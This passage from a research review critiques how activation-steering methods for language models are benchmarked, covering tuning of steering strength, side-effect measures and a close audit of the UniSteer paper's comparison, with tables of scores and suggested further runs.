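| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

Some failures at the control gate are narrow and others are large. Ding and colleagues used their judgement to set the thresholds, after inspecting results on separate development data.

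The robustness result is harder to interpret. The questions have two options, so guessing would give a probability near 0.5, and all four models fall to about that level with Base64. A model that guesses retains 0.5 divided by its original score, so it appears to retain a larger share if the steering was weaker to begin with. The only one of the eight combinations to pass, Gemma with difference-in-means, also had the lowest steered score. Ding and colleagues take the Base64 results as evidence that steering is brittle, but models of this size may be unable to read an encoded question. Measuring the gain over the unsteered model on the same encoded questions would remove the false advantage of weak steering. It would also help with the role-play prompts, which raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 0.75 to 0.86, perhaps because the added text encouraged refusals by itself.

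Reducing the training data did much less harm. The refusal scores of both methods stayed within 0.03 of their original values on all four models when the vectors were built from a tenth of the pairs.

Difference-in-means passed the utility gate on all four models, while ITI failed it on all four. On the smaller Llama model, ITI lowered accuracy on general tests by 0.11. But the search selects α only for its effect on the target behaviour, so it does not account for the damage that the gate later penalises. ITI might have passed at a lower strength, although its effect on refusal would probably have been smaller too.

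PCA's poor results on the smaller Llama model may be due to the strength chosen for it. Ding and colleagues ran it at α = 20, where it gave the correct answer a lower probability than the unsteered model did on five of six tasks. (Two further tasks have identical figures for this model, so at least one set is probably a copying error.) Their grid included α = 0, which is no steering, and the rule should have selected it unless the calibration questions were very different from the test questions.

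Ding and colleagues accept that testing at a single steering strength doesn't show the trade-off across strengths, so a method that fails at one strength could pass at another.

### Limiting damage during the search

Siu and colleagues included a limit on damage in the search, then measured what still changed. They compared five methods for removing refusals and reducing two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias, using three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each method, they searched over layers between a quarter and four fifths of the way through the model and, where the method adds a vector, over whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded every setting whose average KL divergence on harmless instructions was above 0.1 and kept the remaining setting with the best validation score.

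They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, averaged over the target's datasets:

effectiveness = average of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

Going from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore counts as much as going from 0.2 to 0.6. For all other behaviours they computed the typical size of the change, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered − unsteered)²)

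Squaring prevents gains from cancelling losses. If one behaviour improves by 0.1 and another worsens by 0.1, the entanglement is 0.1, while SteerScope's average would be zero. Entanglement suits measures such as political views, where neither direction is an improvement. It is less suitable for abilities, because it counts a better mathematics score as a side effect.

Steering worked best at removing refusals. Most methods add a vector to the activations, but two that instead remove the difference-in-means direction achieved more than half of the possible change in refusals on two of the three models. No method achieved 20 per cent of the possible reduction in bias. Side effects were largest on social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgements. They exceeded 0.10 on the Llama model, while reasoning changed by less than 0.02 on all models. The KL limit evidently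 didn't prevent side effects on social behaviour, which isn't surprising because it is measured only on next-token probabilities at the end of harmless instructions.

The limit still made a large difference. Without it, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. A paper that searched without a limit could therefore report better results than one that used a limit, even if both tested the same methods. Siu and colleagues also tried replacing the limit with a gate that steers only when a prompt resembles those the intervention is meant for. For refusal, this was as effective as searching without a limit and had about as few side effects as searching with one. The gate worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions.

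They also summarise the trade-off by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, but this ratio can be high for a method that does almost nothing. An effectiveness of 0.05 with an entanglement of 0.006 gives 8.3, while 0.60 with 0.10 gives only 6. LAT has ratios above 7 for bias on two models despite its small effect. The ratio is useful only for comparing methods that all steer strongly enough to be worth using.

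### One strength per concept, per benchmark or per method

Researchers also have to decide how often to repeat the search. They can choose a new strength for every concept, one for each benchmark, or one per method for everything. Each choice corresponds to a different situation in practice:

| Level of tuning | Who could work this way | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Per concept | A developer with validation examples for every target | AxBench; ORBIT, for each combination of attributes |
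| Per benchmark | A team that builds a product for one known kind of task | AUSteer, with separate settings for each task |
| Once per method | A service that lets users enter any target | SteerScope's language and data tests; FaithSteer-BENCH |

When a method's strength is tuned separately for each benchmark, its average score can be mistaken for a general result. If the method uses one strength for questions about truthfulness and another for questions about bias, a general assistant could match that average only by knowing which kind of question is coming next, and nobody has built such an assistant.

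Mixing the levels in one table favours the methods with finer tuning. With S_c(α) for the score on concept c and n concepts,

(1/n) Σ_c max_α S_c(α) ≥ max_α (1/n) Σ_c S_c(α)

The left side uses the best strength for each concept, while the right side uses the best shared strength. The left side is never smaller, and the two are equal only if one strength is best for every concept. A method tuned per concept can therefore beat an identical copy of itself that uses a shared strength. The inequality holds when the same scores are used to choose the strength and to report the result. On new test items, tuning per concept can also score lower than using a shared strength, because a choice based on five answers per concept is often wrong.

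Yang and colleagues had a language model write a new instruction for each concept, so their prompting baseline adapts to the concept. But it does this without validation examples, and it would work the same way for a target a user had just typed in. It is therefore fair to compare it with methods that use one steering strength for all concepts. A method that needs a separate search for each concept has an advantage that it wouldn't have with a newly typed target.

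A paper can report both levels for every adjustable method with little extra work, because both can be chosen from the same grid of validation scores. The difference between the two test scores shows how much a user would lose by not retuning.

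## One published comparison examined step by step

Shi and colleagues introduced UniSteer in May 2026 and described a comparison with most of the features of a fair one. They say that they trained every method on the same data mixture, which covers every attribute family in the tests. They also say that they used the benchmarks only for testing and chose the baselines' hyperparameters by grid search on a validation split. The details they give support some of these claims better than others. Where a detail is missing, they may well have done the right thing without reporting it.

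### The method and its results

UniSteer trains a network to turn random noise into activations that fit a written condition, such as "Be evil." To steer, it moves the model's current activation partway back towards noise and then forward again under the desired condition.

Shi and colleagues trained one network for each of three instruction-tuned models, on about 270,000 examples. The examples of broad behaviours come from HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and Persona Vectors, a set of data and tests for character traits. Those of narrow concepts come from AxBench's Concept500 data, and those of constraints, such as ending with a given phrase, come from RECAST, a collection of instructions that each carry many requirements. The share of each source is unknown. Wu and colleagues count 36,216 examples in each of the four Concept500 training sets, so AxBench could make up between 13 per cent of the mixture,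 if one set was used, and 54 per cent, if all four were.

The comparison uses five steering tests. The persona test covers three traits (evil, hallucinating and sycophantic), each graded from 0 to 100. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative, and the AxBench score is the usual harmonic mean from 0 to 2. RECAST-5 has up to five constraints per instruction and RECAST-10 has up to ten. Their score is the percentage of answers that satisfy every constraint a program can check. Each cell below gives UniSteer's score, then the best score among the four baselines (difference-in-means, RepE, LoReFT and ODESteer).

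| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 72.03; difference-in-means 67.33 | 77.67; LoReFT 54.67 | 81.75; difference-in-means 80.67 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.01; ODESteer 72.50 | 71.37; LoReFT 73.90 | 90.80; ODESteer 87.71 |
| AxBench | 0.36; LoReFT 0.42 | 0.74; LoReFT 0.56 | 0.68; LoReFT 0.60 |
| RECAST-5 | 14.66; RepE 14.46 | 12.85; ODESteer 13.66 | 21.49; RepE 21.29 |
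| RECAST-10 | 6.83; difference-in-means and RepE 5.82 | 6.63; difference-in-means 5.22 | 13.05; RepE 11.45 |

UniSteer has the best result in 11 of the 15 cells, though it ties with the unsteered model in one of them, RECAST-5 on the larger Qwen model. ODESteer and LoReFT each have the best result in two cells.

Several of the leads are very small. Most of the RECAST figures match whole numbers of prompts out of 498, so UniSteer's leads over the best baseline there are probably between one and eight prompts. The AxBench test has ten instructions for each of ten concepts. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, which seemed realistic for AxBench, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.085. UniSteer's lead of 0.08 on the larger Qwen model and LoReFT's lead of 0.06 on Llama could therefore both be noise. The 23-point lead on the persona test with the smaller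 Qwen model is much too large to be noise.

### What data each method received

Shi and colleagues write in their appendix that all methods use the shared mixture, either to train parameters or to extract a direction. In the main text they claim only that the baselines' data come from the same source corpora, and they describe a separate selection for each test.

| Test | What the baselines learned from |
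|---|---|
| Persona | Difference-in-means and RepE: 512 examples, filtered by a GPT model for strong expression of the trait. Other learned baselines: the original Persona Vectors training data |
| AxBench | The training examples for each concept in the test |
| RECAST | Examples of the matching type of constraint, such as "end with" |
| TruthfulQA | Not stated |

The two descriptions are compatible if each baseline uses only the relevant part of the mixture. That would be sensible, since examples about C++ syntax would not help in computing a vector for "evil".

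Even on that reading, the filter could matter, because it removes weak examples even though it adds none, and LoReFT learns to imitate whatever answers it trains on. On Llama, difference-in-means raised the persona score from 19 to 67, while LoReFT reached only 21. On AxBench, where both methods learned from the same concepts' examples, LoReFT scored 0.42 and difference-in-means 0.04. The filter may explain part of this reversal, or LoReFT may be worse at broad traits. It is also unclear whether UniSteer's own persona examples went through the filter.

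For TruthfulQA, the baselines needed examples of truthful and untruthful answers. Shi and colleagues don't say which examples they used, and none of the listed sources is mainly about truthfulness, although Persona Vectors covers hallucination. The baselines' scores depend on the choice of examples, while UniSteer's depends on the wording of the written condition, which is all it needs at this point. Zhao and colleagues reported that ODESteer improved on earlier steering methods by 5.7 per cent on TruthfulQA, and in this comparison it leads difference-in-means by 6 to 7 points. The models and measures may differ, but this suggests that ODESteer's examples can't have been very unsuitable.

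On RECAST, a vector for "end with" is the same whatever the required phrase is, so it can only encourage the model to follow that kind of instruction. The model has to get the phrase from the prompt. Every method sees that prompt, but UniSteer's condition also contains the phrase, which is a real advantage of steering by text. The paper does not report how the baselines combined several constraints. Adding ten vectors at full strength could push an activation up to ten times as far as adding one, and a push that large might explain why ODESteer lowered the RECAST-5 score on the larger Qwen model from 21.5 to 15.1.

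Yang and colleagues avoid this sort of ambiguity by stating that all methods in their comparison use the complete Concept500 data except full fine-tuning, which they limit to 20 concepts because of the compute it requires.

### How far the tests are from the training data

Shi and colleagues reason that the mixture covers all the attribute families in the tests and "therefore benchmarks are merely for testing". The second statement doesn't follow from the first. A mixture can cover an attribute precisely because it contains the benchmark's own training data, and for three of the five benchmarks it does. (The fifth, ToxiGen, tests classification of toxic text.) On the scale of separation from shared items to only a shared task, the benchmarks sit in different places:

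| Benchmark | In the mixture? | What the test shares with training |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Yes | The dataset and the traits; perhaps some questions |
| AxBench | Yes | The dataset and probably the concepts; the instructions are new |
| RECAST | Yes, its training part | The dataset and the types of constraint |
| TruthfulQA | No | The attribute |
| ToxiGen | Not listed | The attribute |

The AxBench test uses Concept10, the small set on which Wu and colleagues tuned hyperparameters. Its concepts include rental services and layout attributes in interface design. Concept10 overlaps with Concept500, which is part of UniSteer's training mixture, so UniSteer has probably trained on some or all of the concepts in the test. Both sets exist in four versions, one for each model and layer in AxBench, and counting the shared concepts would require knowing which versions Shi and colleagues used.

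LoReFT also trained on examples of the test concepts, so the overlap doesn't make the comparison with it unfair. But the overlap weakens the claim that the test shows generalisation across descriptions of behaviour. HyperSteer scored 0.13 to 0.16 lower on concepts it hadn't seen. A drop of 0.15 would take UniSteer's score on the larger Qwen model from 0.68 to 0.53, below the 0.60 that LoReFT gets from examples.

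Other researchers have tested their methods on concepts excluded from training. Wu and colleagues trained a network to produce ReFT-r1 directions from descriptions, after removing the Concept500 concepts from its training data. On those concepts, the generated directions scored 0.415 and 0.466 on the two Gemma 2 models, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for directions fitted to examples. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, FLAS, a flow method more similar to UniSteer, scored much higher on held-out concepts, with 1.015 and 1.113 on the same two models. This shows that a flow method can handle new concepts well, but we don't yet know whether UniSteer can.

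It is hard to tell which RECAST prompts Shi and colleagues used for testing. They mention a training part and separate evaluation prompts but don't explain how they divided them. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training set of 30,000 examples and a test with four levels of difficulty. The scores Shi and colleagues report mostly move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 prompts per level rather than the 498 in the original test. They give the unsteered larger Qwen model 21.5 and 12.5 per cent on the two easiest levels, while *RECAST* reports 21.49 and 10.44 per cent on RECAST-5 and RECAST-10. The first scores almost match but the second differ by about two points, so the two papers probably used different sets of prompts.

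Even a clean split would leave the same kinds of constraint in the training and test data. Guo and colleagues' results give an idea of how much that can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the RECAST data and, separately, on the older dataset they had built it from. On RECAST's own test, the models trained on RECAST data scored higher, by 3.6 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. On IFEval, a separate test, Llama scored 2.4 points higher with the RECAST data, but Qwen scored 0.6 lower. The two tests have different scales, but the advantage doesn't fully carry over.

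The persona test has 20 questions for each trait. The mixture includes trait data from the same source as the test, and Shi and colleagues don't say whether any of the test questions appear in it.

That leaves TruthfulQA as the only steering test that uses a separate dataset, and UniSteer's results there are mixed. It came third on Llama, behind ODESteer and LoReFT, second on the smaller Qwen model and first on the larger one. On the other four tests, it beat every baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations of test and model. The overlap between training and test datasets may not explain this difference, since the baselines learned from the same datasets, but there is little evidence that UniSteer's advantage extends beyond its training sources.

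On ToxiGen, UniSteer had the best or joint best accuracy on all three models, from 0.80 to 0.85, so its network has learned something about toxicity that applies to other data. This is only a little evidence that UniSteer steers well, because the accuracy is for detecting toxicity, and in AxBench methods that were good at detection were often poor at steering.

### How the settings were chosen

Shi and colleagues describe a grid search on a validation split for three baselines. They searched over the strength α for RepE and LoReFT (they added α to LoReFT themselves) and over the number of integration steps for ODESteer. For difference-in-means they mention α but no search, though they may have run one without reporting it. If they used one fixed α, it could suit some models and not others, because activations differ in size between models. On the persona test, difference-in-means scored 67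 with Llama and 81 with the larger Qwen model, but only 28 with the smaller Qwen model. A badly chosen α would produce that pattern, but so would a smaller Qwen model that is hard to steer.

ODESteer may not have had its strength tuned either. Shi and colleagues say that the number of steps controls granularity. If more steps also means smaller steps, the total strength stays about the same. On the persona test, ODESteer scored 17 on Llama and 12 on the larger Qwen model, close to the unsteered scores of 19 and 5, as one would expect if the steering were too weak.

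Some baselines scored below the unsteered model, which a hyperparameter search should mostly prevent. LoReFT with α = 0 is the unsteered model, yet LoReFT scored lower than that in all six RECAST cells. RepE lowered the larger Qwen model's TruthfulQA score from 85.9 to 82.0. The LoReFT losses are at most eight prompts, but the RepE loss is about 32 questions. Either the grid left out very small strengths, or scores on the validation questions did not predict test scores well.

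Shi and colleagues also don't report which layers they used for the baselines, while UniSteer acts at the middle layer of each model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which also steered the larger Qwen model towards personality traits, applied its single-layer methods at the layers that the Persona Vectors study had found most effective. Difference-in-means is only 1.1 points behind UniSteer on that model, so a better layer could put it ahead.

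The persona score averages the trait grade only over answers with a coherence grade above 40 out of 100, so incoherent answers don't lower it. If one method gives 600 coherent answers with an average grade of 70, and another gives 100 coherent answers with an average of 80 and 500 that are gibberish, the second method scores higher. A search that maximises this score can therefore choose a steering strength that makes most answers incoherent. Shi and colleagues plot the trait grade against coherence for the evil trait, which helps, but the share of dropped answers for every method would be more useful.

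UniSteer's own settings are the number of steps, how far back towards noise the activation goes, and a guidance scale w, which amplifies the difference between the network's output with and without the condition. Shi and colleagues tuned these settings separately for each model and benchmark.

| Test | Distance back to noise | Values of w searched |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 50% | 8 to 29 in steps of 3 |
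| TruthfulQA, Llama | 50% | 5 to 25 in steps of 5 |
| TruthfulQA, smaller Qwen | 50% | 5 to 20 in steps of 5 |
| TruthfulQA, larger Qwen | 50% | 7, 10 and 13 |
| AxBench | 60% | 50 to 70 in steps of 5 |
| RECAST-5 and RECAST-10 | 10% | 5 to 30 in steps of 5 |

The AxBench search range for w doesn't overlap with any of the others. Shi and colleagues present UniSteer as a single interface in which the user changes only the text, but a user who types in a new condition would not know whether to use a w of 10 or 60. A range that begins at 50 also suggests that someone tried lower values first, so the table probably understates the number of trials.

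They name no validation split for these searches. The problem is clearest for TruthfulQA, where they score all 817 questions, so any validation questions drawn from it were also test questions. The validation questions may have come from somewhere else, but the source is unknown.

The next table shows the estimated selection optimism for the larger Qwen model in the worst case, where the test questions were also used to choose w and all values of w are equally good.

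| Test | Values of w | UniSteer's lead | Optimism, independent errors | Optimism, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 3 | 3.1 points | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| AxBench | 5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| RECAST-10 | 6 | 1.6 points | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The TruthfulQA lead would remain unless Shi and colleagues tried many more settings than they list, but the other two leads might disappear. If the baselines' settings were also chosen on test questions, the baselines' scores would be inflated too, and some of the error in the comparison would cancel out.

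### Runs that would settle the ranking

Most of the useful checks need no new training of UniSteer:

| Run | Result it could change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means at several layers and strengths, starting from α = 0 | Persona on Llama and the larger Qwen model, where it trails by 4.7 and 1.1 points | 600 short answers per setting |
| LoReFT trained on the 512 filtered examples | Persona, mainly on the smaller Qwen model | A few short training runs |
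| ODESteer with a search over its total push | Persona; RECAST-5 on the larger Qwen model | New answers only |
| Settings chosen on half of TruthfulQA and tested on the other half | TruthfulQA, for every method | New answers only |
| UniSteer without the test concepts and their close relatives | AxBench | Full retraining for each model |

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) turns TruthfulQA's 817 questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs, splits them into two halves by question, and cross-validates each steering method on the halves. Shi and colleagues could use the same split only to choose settings, without changing their training data. TruthfulQA would then remain separate from the datasets in the mixture.

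A prompting baseline, which is missing from all the tables, might be the most informative addition. UniSteer takes its target as text, so anyone who can use it on an open model can also put the same text in the prompt. Prompting had the highest average score in AxBench. On RECAST, the prompts already contain the constraints, so the unsteered model is in effect the prompting baseline, and UniSteer improves on it by 0 to 2.6 points. It is unknown how UniSteer compares with prompting for personas, concepts and truthfulness.

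Readers could answer many of these questions from released code, without new runs. As of 12 June 2026, the Hugging Face page for Shi and colleagues' paper linked to no model, dataset or demo, and the paper had no link to code, though links may have appeared since. Shi and colleagues invited feedback on that page, and the most useful things to ask for would be the list of training examples and the settings they chose for each baseline.
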